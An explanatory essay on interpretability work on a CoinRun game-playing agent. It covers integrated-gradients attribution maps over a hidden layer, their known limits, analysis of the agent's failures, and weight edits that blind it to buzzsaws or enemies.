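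When Hilton and colleagues reduced the attributions to four directions, they labelled them "Buzzsaw obstacle", "Coin", "Enemy moving left" and "Agent or enemy moving right". The first four of the 16 activation directions were two kinds of left-facing wall, the velocity information or left edge of the screen, and the left end of a platform. The comparison is imperfect because four directions chosen from a set of 16 may not be the four that NMF would find if limited to four. But the attribution directions are clearly closer to what a player would care about. As before, each attribution direction was close to a single channel, so the method in effect picked the channels that mattered most to the forecast.

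The researchers gave each direction a colour and built an interface that shows the observation next to two copies, one overlaid with the positive attributions and one with the negative. A legend shows dataset examples for each colour, and hovering over an entry isolates that feature. The full version covers an entire game, with video controls, a timeline of compressed frames, the network's outputs, and the action the agent sampled at each step. A user can therefore stop where the forecast suddenly drops and look for the object that lowered it.

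The full version also blurs each attribution over neighbouring positions, so that the coloured area gives an idea of its strength. Without the blur, a large attribution might occupy one tiny square. The blur does make the location somewhat less precise.

### Few positions, odd signs and leftovers

In the frame that Hilton and colleagues used to demonstrate the four colours, ten of the 4,096 combinations of position and direction, about a quarter of a percent, accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. The researchers suggest that the attribution may be this sparse because the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels, the same shortcut they used to explain the clouds of colour. That is possible, but a network that recognised whole coins might produce an equally sparse map, because a frame contains only a few important objects and each detector responds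 most strongly at one spot. They also describe the frame as cherry-picked, so the 80% may not be typical.

Attribution was usually positive for coins and negative for enemies, as one would expect. But in one frame, the buzzsaw direction had positive attribution at one position towards the left and negative attribution right next to it. It is hard to see why a buzzsaw would raise the agent's forecast at one position and lower it at the next.

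Hilton and colleagues' best guess is collinearity, which means two things occur together so regularly that their effects can't be separated using the training data. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The table shows what each version would do in four situations.

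| In view | 1% for each | 3% for the coin, −1% for the wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin and long wall | +2% | +2% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Coin only | +1% | +3% |
| Long wall only | +1% | −1% |

If the last two situations never come up in training, both versions forecast equally well, so training doesn't favour either one. Nearby pixels are also correlated, which could explain the two neighbouring buzzsaw positions. A large negative effect at one and a smaller positive effect at the other would add up to a reasonable forecast whenever both responded. Collinearity explains why training wouldn't correct an odd sign, but not why the sign appeared, and the researchers didn't test whether collinearity was the cause.

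In the 3% and −1% version, the map would be accurate because the network does subtract 1% for the wall. An attribution of +1% would misrepresent the calculation. But the map wouldn't show that long walls are dangerous in CoinRun, or that the agent avoids them. Two networks that play and forecast equally well could also have very different maps.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents this difficulty as a theorem that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a third network adds 3% for the wall and subtracts 1% for the coin. A faithful ranking puts the wall first for this network and the coin first for an earlier one. A stable ranking, which has to be the same for both networks, is wrong about one of them, and leaving the two features unranked makes the ranking incomplete. A proof assistant has checked the argument, but that doesn't establish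 how well its assumptions fit a given network. The theorem is a reason not to generalise from one agent's map to what CoinRun agents in general rely on, though it doesn't rule out a faithful map of that one agent.

The third oddity appeared in frames where something unusual pushed the network's outputs to extreme values. In one, the network mistook the agent for a buzzsaw, and most features had a lot of both positive and negative attribution. Hilton and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest the features may interact in more complicated ways than usual. The ten-step approximation might also be less accurate in such frames, which is another reason to check the sums.

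These frames also often had a large part of their attribution outside all of the NMF directions, which the interface displays as an extra "residual" feature. The residual is probably large because NMF gives every frame equal weight, so a few strange frames hardly influence the directions it finds. But researchers often most want to understand the strange frames, because those are where the network makes mistakes.

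### Other ways to divide the same total

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided. In the toy network, suppose a rises from 0 to 1 before b does. F stays at 0 while a rises and climbs to 1 as b rises, so b gets all the credit. If b rises first, a gets all the credit. If both rise together, along the straight path, each gets 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path by appealing to symmetry. They argue that two inputs that play the same role and have the same value should get the same share, and they show that no other single path guarantees this. An average over several paths can also guarantee it, but may divide the credit differently. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path. Averaging over the two orders in which the numbers could rise,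 a method from economics, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others had found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and they prove that different sets of conditions do single out the method. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that curved paths keep all the method's other guarantees, except possibly symmetry. These results apply to hidden layers as well as pixels, because the mathematics doesn't depend on what the inputs to F represent.

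The attribution also depends on the path's starting point, or baseline. If the toy network's path started at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), a would never change and b would get the full credit. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image, so black pixels get no credit even when they belong to an object that matters. Zero is a more natural choice for layer 2b, where it means that no detector has responded. But almost certainly no CoinRun frame produces zeros across the whole layer, since every frame contains the agent and some scenery. The path also runs through half-strength versions of all the detectors' responses to a frame, which the upper layers never received in training.

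Using zero as the baseline also hides the effect of absent features. The formula multiplies by the activation, so a detector that isn't active always gets an attribution of zero. The maps can show that an enemy lowers the forecast, but they can't show that the absence of enemies raises it, even when that is why the forecast is high. If the baseline were the average activations, a detector that was less active than usual could get a nonzero attribution.

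Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions, however the networks work inside. Their method meets this requirement for attributions to pixels but not for attributions to a hidden layer such as 2b, because two such networks could have quite different channels there. That is an advantage in this study, since Hilton and colleagues wanted to know how this particular network works inside.

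### A share of the credit is not an effect

An activation's attribution can differ from how much the output would fall without it. In the toy network, a and b each get an attribution of 0.5, but if either drops to 0 while the other stays at 1, F falls from 1 to 0. The two only have an effect together, and integrated gradients splits that effect between them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

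*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much stronger result about small changes for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A linear method gives a feature that doesn't interact with the others the same attribution it would get alone. Integrated gradients and the widely used SHAP are both complete and linear. Someone who sees only the attributions from such a method, and knows only that the model belongs to a reasonably flexible class, can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when predicting how the output responds to a small change in a feature.

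The problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose one function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature does the same. Another rises to 1.2 by the time the feature reaches 0.8, then falls back to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, because both functions rise by 1 overall. But increasing the feature slightly beyond 1 raises the first function and lowers the second. A third function could rise and return to 0, which would give the feature an attribution of 0 despite its strong influence. In all three cases, the ordinary gradient would correctly give the effect of a small change.

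This criticism applies to layer 2b because the theorem covers any inputs that vary continuously, and the upper layers of the CoinRun network are probably flexible enough to meet its conditions. A positive attribution for a coin therefore doesn't prove that a stronger response from the coin channel would raise the forecast further.

Like the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues about a unit's extremes, however, this result concerns what can be guaranteed for a whole class of models, and doesn't show that any particular map is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods are correct for linear models, so attributions become more informative the closer F is to linear. Beyond the worst case, they also found failures on average over a family of polynomial models, and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

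They recommend deciding precisely what to find out and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. This would take little compute for CoinRun. A researcher could reduce the coin channel's activation by 10%, or set it to zero, at the coin's position, then rerun the upper layers and record how the value changed. Doing this for each of the main features in a few thousand frames would show how often an attribution has the same sign as the actual effect.

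### Would the maps look right for a broken network?

A heatmap might highlight the right objects regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward, and recalculated the maps at each stage. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change drastically.

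Randomising the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, produced almost the same maps for a randomised network as for the trained one. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attribution stayed similar. But the correlation between signed attributions and the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

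Adebayo and colleagues got a similar result from networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which can only memorise the answers. The integrated-gradients maps for handwritten digits changed, particularly in their signs, but the digit was still clearly visible. They trace this to the formula, which multiplies the input by a kind of average gradient. The map is therefore blank wherever the input is zero, and the digit's shape remains even when the gradient is meaningless.

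Part of this criticism applies only to pixel maps. A picture of a bird contains the bird's outline before any network processes it, whereas the coin channel in layer 2b responds to coins only because the lower layers have learned to detect them. But the formula for the CoinRun maps also multiplies by activations. If someone randomised only the layers above 2b, coloured patches would probably still appear on coins and buzzsaws, because layer 2b would still detect them.

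The patches land on sensible objects, which is evidence about what layer 2b detects, but the dataset examples had already suggested that. Only the signs and relative sizes of the attributions add information about the forecast, and some of the signs were odd. Hilton and colleagues don't report a randomisation test, which would need no new training and would show how much of the maps' plausibility comes from the upper layers.

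Later work complicates these tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation and found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell to near zero once the last layer was random, which counts in the method's favour. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data. Even guided backpropagation passed on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Results on photographs therefore may not carry over to CoinRun, where frames contain several small objects, much like those designed images.

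### Changing the game to test a map

For game-playing agents, the most direct criticism came a year before the CoinRun study. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps (maps of which parts of the screen matter to the network). Only three of those claims had support from further or more direct experiments. Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own in modified Atari games where they could move objects.

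In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Maps often highlight a tunnel that the agent has opened through the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the maps should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened in one direction of movement and strengthened in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern. The highlighting depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so it was poor evidence that the agent aims for tunnels in general.

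The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The first was that the agent used the displayed score to find its way, because the maps highlighted it. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the highlighting varied over time in nearly the same way in each case. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was between 0.04 and 0.27. The second claim was that the maps highlighted enemies more when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed the highlighting.

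None of these maps used integrated gradients or a hidden layer, so the results don't count directly against the CoinRun maps. Working from layer 2b also removes one source of error. A researcher who sees a bright patch on a pixel map has to guess whether the network recognised a tunnel or merely reacted to a colour at that position. A layer 2b map shows which detector responded, although the detector's label can still be wrong.

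But a finding such as "the coin channel raised the forecast by 4%" doesn't establish that "the agent is trying to reach the coin". Atrey and colleagues recommend stating what stands out, what the agent has learned to recognise, and what it does as a result, then changing the game to see whether the claim holds. This advice applies to any kind of map. Hilton and colleagues didn't move objects around in the game, but they did test two of their features by editing the network's weights, which is more than most of the surveyed papers had done.

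Maps can still provide useful leads. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions, although they were bonded to different neighbours. When they investigated, they found that the network's design didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

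*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a broad survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues, roughly reflects the current debate. They consider attribution helpful for debugging, initial audits and deciding what to examine more closely, but insufficient by itself to explain a network's internal computation. They observe that attribution to internal layers begins to overlap with the more detailed study of mechanisms, but that concerns about its reliability remain. They think researchers who want to make causal claims should also remove or alter the features that attribution identifies.

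### A forecast is not a choice of move

Nearly all of the study's maps explain the value function, which plays no part in choosing moves. The policy probably relies on many of the same features, because it shares every layer except the last with the value function, but it can weight them very differently.

A buzzsaw might be the only reason the agent jumps at a given moment, yet barely lower the forecast because the agent almost always survives it. The end of a platform also requires a jump but may pose no threat to a skilled player. This could partly explain why platform ends were so common among the activation directions and absent from the four attribution directions. A coin could instead raise the forecast a great deal when it comes into view, while the agent keeps moving right as it would have without the coin. The maps don't distinguish these possibilities, which matters for later experiments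 that move the coin.

Integrated gradients also works for the policy if F outputs one of the nine action scores instead of the value. The results would be harder to read, because only the differences between scores affect the agent's choice. Adding the same amount to all nine leaves every probability unchanged. A researcher would have to ask, for example, what raised the score for jumping compared with the score for walking right, and "good news" and "bad news" would no longer fit the answers. A single picture can also cover both outputs. One of the Breakout maps in Atrey and colleagues' paper shows the choice of action in blue and the estimate of reward in red.

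In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether explaining actions should be the goal. They argue that an explanation of an agent's exact outputs explains the network rather than the agent. A self-driving car that steers left by 0.12 and one that steers left by 0.15 are both avoiding the same oncoming vehicle, so explaining the difference adds only clutter. Two agents may also both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to dodge a different ball, and an explanation that considers only the action would treat them alike.

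Yang and colleagues therefore look for the parts of the screen that an agent needs to see to earn the same reward. They train a second network to mask the rest of the screen, let the agent act on the masked version, and compare its reward with and without the mask. Maps of the value function don't serve this purpose, because the value function is only a forecast of reward. A feature can raise the forecast even if the agent would earn the same reward without seeing it.

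## What did the agent's mistakes reveal?

The trained agent fails about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues replayed a few of these failures in their interface and report that they could usually work out what had gone wrong. They published three cases step by step. The network's lack of memory and unlucky draws from the policy often contributed. The researchers also searched for moments when the forecast jumped for no good reason, and found two where the network had responded to an object that wasn't there.

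### Three failures

In the first case, the character is in mid-air when a moving enemy passes in front of a buzzsaw. The agent steers too far to the right while the buzzsaw is hidden, and the buzzsaw reappears too late for the agent to avoid it.

Most of this explanation comes from the video, which shows the enemy covering the buzzsaw and the character drifting into it. The network has no memory, which explains why it didn't respond to the buzzsaw once it was hidden. Attribution can show that the buzzsaw lowered the forecast while it was visible, which would suggest that the network had recognised it. Without that evidence, it would be possible that the network had failed to detect the buzzsaw even before the enemy covered it. But an attribution map of the forecast can't show that the agent would have steered differently if the buzzsaw had stayed in view.

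In the second case, the character is standing on a box. The agent presses down, and the character steps off the box onto an enemy. Hilton and colleagues explain this as an attempt to delay a jump, since pressing down can also cancel one. Waiting this way can be fatal on a box, although it is harmless on flat ground.

The video shows the fall, and the interface's record of moves shows that the agent pressed down. The purpose of the move is inferred from what pressing down usually achieves. Maps of the value function could show that the enemy lowered the predicted value, but not why the policy gave any probability to pressing down. Lack of memory doesn't obviously explain this case either, since the character has a distinct pose when it is about to jump, and layer 2b has detectors for both boxes and enemies.

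In the third case, the agent jumps towards a platform. The view stays centred on the character, so as the character rises, the platform slides down and out of the frame. The agent then fails to move far enough to the right to land on it. Again, the video shows the platform disappearing, but we can only infer from the agent's path that it was heading there. Attribution could support that inference by showing that the platform affected the forecast until it vanished.

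A person playing the game would remember the buzzsaw and the platform for the second or so that they were out of view. Giving the network a memory might therefore prevent such failures, but it could also make the agent worse at new levels. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that agents with a memory, or with several recent frames, generalised less well than agents that relied on the painted velocity squares.

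### How much was bad luck?

Training encourages some of the randomness in the agent's moves. The standard CoinRun settings include an entropy bonus, a small addition to the training objective that favours spreading probability over several actions, so that the agent keeps trying different moves. Cobbe and colleagues found that increasing the randomness during training improved performance on new levels more than dropout, data augmentation or the other standard remedies for overfitting that they tried.

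Because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, it occasionally picks one that kills it. If the policy gave "down" a probability of 2% when the agent was on top of that box, the fall was mostly bad luck and reveals little about what the network detects. If the probability was 70%, the network was making a systematic error that the agent would probably repeat in similar situations. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that luck played a part in many failures, but they don't estimate how large a part.

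### Measuring surprise

To search for errors in the network, Hilton and colleagues used generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which measures how much better or worse things turned out after a move than the value function had forecast. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed it for training, where it determines which moves become more likely. It starts from the error in a single step:

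δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the forecast at step t, rₜ is the reward for that step and γ is the discount factor. If the forecasts are accurate, these errors average out to zero. GAE adds the later errors to the first one, with weights that shrink at each step:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first error counts, so the result is only as accurate as the next forecast. At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the discounted reward the agent actually got minus V(sₜ). This result doesn't depend on later forecasts being right, but it varies a lot with luck later in the game. Schulman and colleagues treat values in between as a compromise.

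Hilton and colleagues kept the training settings, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. Each weight is then about 0.949 times the one before, so an error 13 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one.

Suppose the forecast goes from 0.95 to 0.98 and back to 0.95, with no reward. The one-step errors are

0.999 × 0.98 − 0.95 = +0.029

0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98 = −0.031

The table assumes that there are no further errors after the spike.

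| Step | Value | One-step error | GAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the spike | 0.95 | +0.029 | −0.0004 |
| At the spike | 0.98 | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| After the spike | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the step before the spike, the forecast's rise and fall almost cancel in the generalized advantage estimate (GAE). GAE therefore stands out only in the frame with the inflated forecast, which makes that frame easy to find. It is negative there because the game turned out worse than forecast.

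If the value is 0.95 and the character dies, the one-step error is −0.95, because there is no reward and nothing left to forecast. That is about thirty times the size of the error at the spike. GAE also carries the error back to earlier moves. If the value did not fall before the death, GAE is still about −0.48 thirteen steps earlier. A run of low GAE values can therefore lead a researcher to a death without identifying the move that caused it.

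An unusual GAE doesn't always mean that the network made a mistake. The forecast could have been reasonable at the time, and an enemy might then have turned round unexpectedly, so someone still has to look at the frames. The search is also better at finding sudden errors than gradual ones. If the forecast drifted 3% too high over 100 steps and then drifted back, each one-step error would be only about 0.0003, and the search would probably miss it.

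### A coin and a buzzsaw that weren't there

The search turned up a couple of cases that Hilton and colleagues call hallucinations. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to appear next to a wall. An accurate forecast would be 98% if the agent were certain to reach a coin in about 20 steps, and 95% if it were certain to reach one in about 51 steps.

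In the other case, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single step, as if the agent faced an extra 10% risk of death. The character was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, and the network mistook it for a buzzsaw. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but the map showed a larger negative attribution around the character.

Attribution helped explain these cases more than it helped explain the three failures. The video shows only an agent running past some scenery while a number jumps, but the attribution maps show which part of the frame was responsible and which detector responded to it. The buzzsaw case is less clear than the coin case because most features in its frame had large attributions of both signs.

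The wall may have contributed to the false coin detection. Since coins and long walls always appear together, a detector could have learned to respond more strongly to something yellow when a wall is next to it. Removing the wall from the frame would show whether the value still rose.

Atrey and colleagues warn about explanations like these. Their survey includes the claim that an Atari agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and they couldn't see how such a claim could be disproved. The CoinRun explanations can be more precise because they name a detector and a position. Setting the buzzsaw channel to zero around the character should return the value to about 94%. If it stayed near 85%, the explanation would be wrong.

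Neither mistake changed the agent's behaviour, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to how brief the mistakes were. The value function doesn't choose moves, so the spikes themselves could do no harm. The false responses in layer 2b also reach the policy and could have altered the action probabilities, but only one move depended on those probabilities. The network then received a new frame, and the same lack of memory that made covered buzzsaws dangerous kept it from carrying the mistake forward. A similar mistake could still kill the character if it came when a single wrong move was fatal.

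### Putting the buzzsaw back

Hilton and colleagues describe the three failures as cherry-picked. They say they could usually explain the failures they examined, but they don't say how many they examined or how many they couldn't explain. In a separate test on 10,000 levels, the agent failed 73, about half of them by hitting a buzzsaw. The three chosen cases can't show in how many of those failures the buzzsaw had been out of view.

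Looking only at failures also leaves out the levels that the agent completes, where enemies presumably pass in front of buzzsaws too. If the agent nearly always survives this, a covered buzzsaw is at most part of the explanation, and the rest might be bad timing or an unlucky draw.

The most important missing experiment is to put the hidden object back and check whether the agent survives. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make a similar complaint about research on agents that carry out long tasks, where a judge often reads the record of a finished run and names the failure. They want researchers to restore the state from the middle of the run, change only the history the agent sees, and let it continue.

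*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes such a procedure for agents that use software tools. The procedure restores the situation before a suspect action by replaying the earlier actions, and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. It then substitutes a different action and lets the same agent continue. A comparison run starts from the same restored situation but repeats the original action, so any effect of restarting shows up in both runs.

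CoinRun is well suited to this because the same seed always generates the same level. A test of the first failure could go like this:

1. Start the level from its seed and replay the recorded moves until just before the enemy covers the buzzsaw. Check that every frame matches the original.
2. From then on, draw the buzzsaw in front of the enemy in the frames that the network receives, without changing the game itself.
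3. Let the agent play on 1,000 times with new random draws.
4. Do the same with unaltered frames.

If the agent died in 80% of the unaltered runs and 5% of the altered ones, the explanation would be convincing. If it died in 80% of both, seeing the buzzsaw wouldn't have helped. If it died in only 3% of the unaltered runs, the original death would have been mostly bad luck.

The replay has to restore any random numbers the game uses as well as the objects' positions. In a check by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, restoring the game's place in the random number sequence made all 24 cases match the live run.

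Removing the enemy would reveal the buzzsaw more easily, but it would also remove a hazard. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, meaning one that unintentionally changes other relevant things. Drawing the buzzsaw in front of the enemy has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it hides part of the enemy. Further runs could cover that part with plain background instead, to check whether the buzzsaw itself made the difference.

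The claim that the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it needs a different test. *ACTER* (2024), a method for diagnosing failures in reinforcement learning, starts a few steps before a failure and searches for moves that would have avoided it. CoinRun has seven distinct moves if the three idle actions count as one, so there are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible sequences of five moves, few enough to try them all. If any sequence that began when the buzzsaw reappeared got the character past it, the agent could have avoided the buzzsaw but didn't.

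The other two failures would need different changes. For the fall from the box, the researcher would replace the down action with an idle one and let the agent continue. For the missed landing, they could paint the platform along the bottom edge of the frame after it dropped out of view and see whether the agent kept steering right.

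## Did editing the network confirm what the features do?

If, as the labels and maps suggest, one channel in layer 2b detects buzzsaws and the policy relies on it, an agent that can't use that channel should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Hilton and colleagues tested two such predictions by changing the trained network's weights by hand, with no further training. They tried to blind the agent to buzzsaws in one version and to enemies moving left in another, using a method Cammarata had developed.

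### Removing a direction

The researchers started from a direction that NMF had found in the attributions, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle". Call it v. It is a list of 32 numbers, one for each channel. From it they built the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / |v|²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, and |v|² is the sum of the squares of v's entries. Multiplying a list of activations by P subtracts the part that points along v and keeps the rest.

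Suppose there are only two channels and v = (3, 4). Then |v|² = 25, and P has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). An activation that points along v disappears:

P(3, 4) = (0.64 × 3 − 0.48 × 4, −0.48 × 3 + 0.36 × 4) = (0, 0)

An activation at right angles to v stays the same:

P(4, −3) = (0.64 × 4 + 0.48 × 3, −0.48 × 4 − 0.36 × 3) = (4, −3)

An activation of (7, 1) is the sum of these two, so it becomes (4, −3).

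The next convolutional layer, 3a, looks at windows of 5 by 5 positions. For each of the 25 positions, it has a table K of 32 by 32 weights, which connects the 32 incoming channels to its own 32. If a is the list of activations at one position, that position contributes Kᵀa to the output. Hilton and colleagues replaced every K with PK. Because P is symmetric,

(PK)ᵀa = Kᵀ(Pa)

so layer 3a now gives the output it would have given if someone had removed v from the activations first. Layer 2b still responds to buzzsaws exactly as before, but the response along v no longer reaches anything above it, since the network has no shortcuts around layer 3a.

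Each direction was nearly a single channel. When v is exactly one channel, such as (0, 1), P sets that channel to zero. Blinding the agent to buzzsaws was therefore nearly the same as zeroing the 800 weights that layer 3a applies to one channel, about 0.2% of the network.

A direction that mixed several channels would have caused two complications. The edit can produce negative numbers, like the −3 above, which layer 3a never received in training. The pooling step between 2b and 3a also squares each channel's activations separately, so it doesn't always preserve a mixed direction. Neither complication matters much when v is close to one channel.

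The edit applies to the whole screen because layer 3a uses the same weights at every position. If a channel also serves another function in some part of the frame, the edit removes that function too.

### What the edited agents ran into

Hilton and colleagues ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the character. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

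| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-enemy edit | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit raised the number of levels in which a buzzsaw killed the agent from 37 to 1,276, about 34 times as many. The enemy edit raised deaths by left-moving enemies from 16 to 469, about 29 times as many. Neither edit increased deaths from the other hazard. Deaths by left-moving enemies stayed at 16 under the buzzsaw edit, and deaths by buzzsaw went from 37 to 36 under the enemy edit.

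This crossed pattern is the study's best evidence that the labels are meaningful. If the edits had only made the agent play worse in general, as damage almost anywhere in a network can, it would have died more often from everything.

The extra deaths after the edits also show that the policy depends on the same two channels, something the maps of the value function had not shown.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026), a study of image classifiers, shows why the crossed pattern matters. Kousar and Zia ablated, or removed, blocks of a network one at a time by replacing each block's output with its average. They then disturbed the same block by the same amount but shuffled the channels, so that the disturbance was unrelated to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision network, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage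 points on average, and the shuffled disturbance lowered it by almost exactly as much. Most of the damage therefore came from disturbing a sensitive part of the network and would have occurred whatever the block computed. In two other networks, removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than the shuffled disturbance did, so the test can detect a block's contribution when there is one.

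Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any removal with the removal of random components of the same size. Hilton and colleagues didn't run this control, which in CoinRun would have meant switching off each of the other channels in turn. Probably few of them would have multiplied buzzsaw deaths by 34 without changing enemy deaths, but the experiment would have shown how many.

### Were the edits as targeted as claimed?

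According to Hilton and colleagues, the edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. The results of the buzzsaw edit are consistent with this. An agent killed by a buzzsaw has fewer chances to die of something else, which could hide harm to its other abilities, but only about 13% of levels ended that way, so they can't have hidden much.

The claim is harder to accept for the enemy edit. Deaths by right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97, far too large an increase to be chance. The researchers attribute this to enemies changing direction. An agent that fails to notice an enemy coming towards it may still be in the enemy's path when the enemy turns round, and the death then counts under "moving right".

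That is plausible, but the channel might also respond, though more weakly, to enemies moving right, which its strongest examples wouldn't show. If so, the edit had the expected effect and the label was too narrow. Replaying the 97 levels would show how many of the enemies were moving left when they came into view, and measuring the channel's response to right-moving enemies would be even quicker. Hilton and colleagues don't report doing either.

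How targeted the edit looks depends on what one counts as the target. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of its effects on all the behaviours tested. Using the changes in death rates, the buzzsaw edit scores

12.39 / (12.39 + 0.00 + 0.04 + 0.03) = 99%

The enemy edit scores 84% if the target is enemies moving left, and over 99% if it is enemies in general.

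Death rates can also miss changes in the agent's behavior. The original agent died from right-moving enemies only 12 times in 10,000 levels, so a rise to 18 would have been indistinguishable from chance. The table would not have shown whether an edited agent hesitated more or took longer to finish.

### Partly blind

The large rise from 0.37% to 12.76% doesn't show how blind the agent had become, so Hilton and colleagues ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws that could still kill the character. Hitting a buzzsaw killed it in 32.20% of levels. In the rest, presumably, no buzzsaw was in the way or the character happened to jump over it.

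The edit therefore produced this share of the extra deaths that complete blindness would cause:

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 39%

The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure, but couldn't get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws than the feature their interface had identified.

The agent may still have detected buzzsaws through "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", one of the 16 activation directions Hilton and colleagues listed, which often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw on them. Removing it might blind the agent further, but would probably also spoil some of its jumps, and similar damage limited the repeated edits. Hilton and colleagues don't say which directions they removed, so this is a guess. Layer 3a might also detect buzzsaws through several channels that each respond to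 part of one.

The 39% is a share of deaths, and the agent may have lost a quite different share of its ability to detect buzzsaws. It sees a buzzsaw in many frames as it approaches and may need to recognise it in only a few of them to jump in time, so an edit that erased the buzzsaw from half of those frames might cause few deaths. The same figure could also come from an agent that misses some buzzsaws completely, for example against certain backgrounds, and sees the others well.

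The researchers report no test with invisible enemies, so a death rate of 4.69% could mean that the agent was almost completely blind to enemies moving left, or that it still noticed most of them.

### How a backup stays hidden

Two small networks show how a detector can matter without appearing to. In both, a and b are detectors that respond to the same buzzsaw, and F is a warning that depends on them. The table gives the integrated gradients attributions, with a baseline of zero, and the value of F after removing one or both detectors.

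| | F = min(1, a + b), with a = 1 and b = 1 | F = max(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution to a | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attribution to b | 0.5 | 0 |
| F with both | 1 | 1 |
| F without a | 1 | 0.9 |
| F without b | 1 | 1 |
| F without either | 0 | 0 |

In the network with the minimum, removing either detector alone does nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Attribution does better here because it gives each detector half the credit. In the network with the maximum, b gets no attribution and removing it changes nothing, so both methods would suggest that b doesn't matter, even though it supplies 90% of the warning once a is removed.

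The CoinRun interface would miss a detector like that. It could also miss many weak detectors, even if each received a little attribution, because it showed only a few directions, chosen to account for as much of the attribution as possible.

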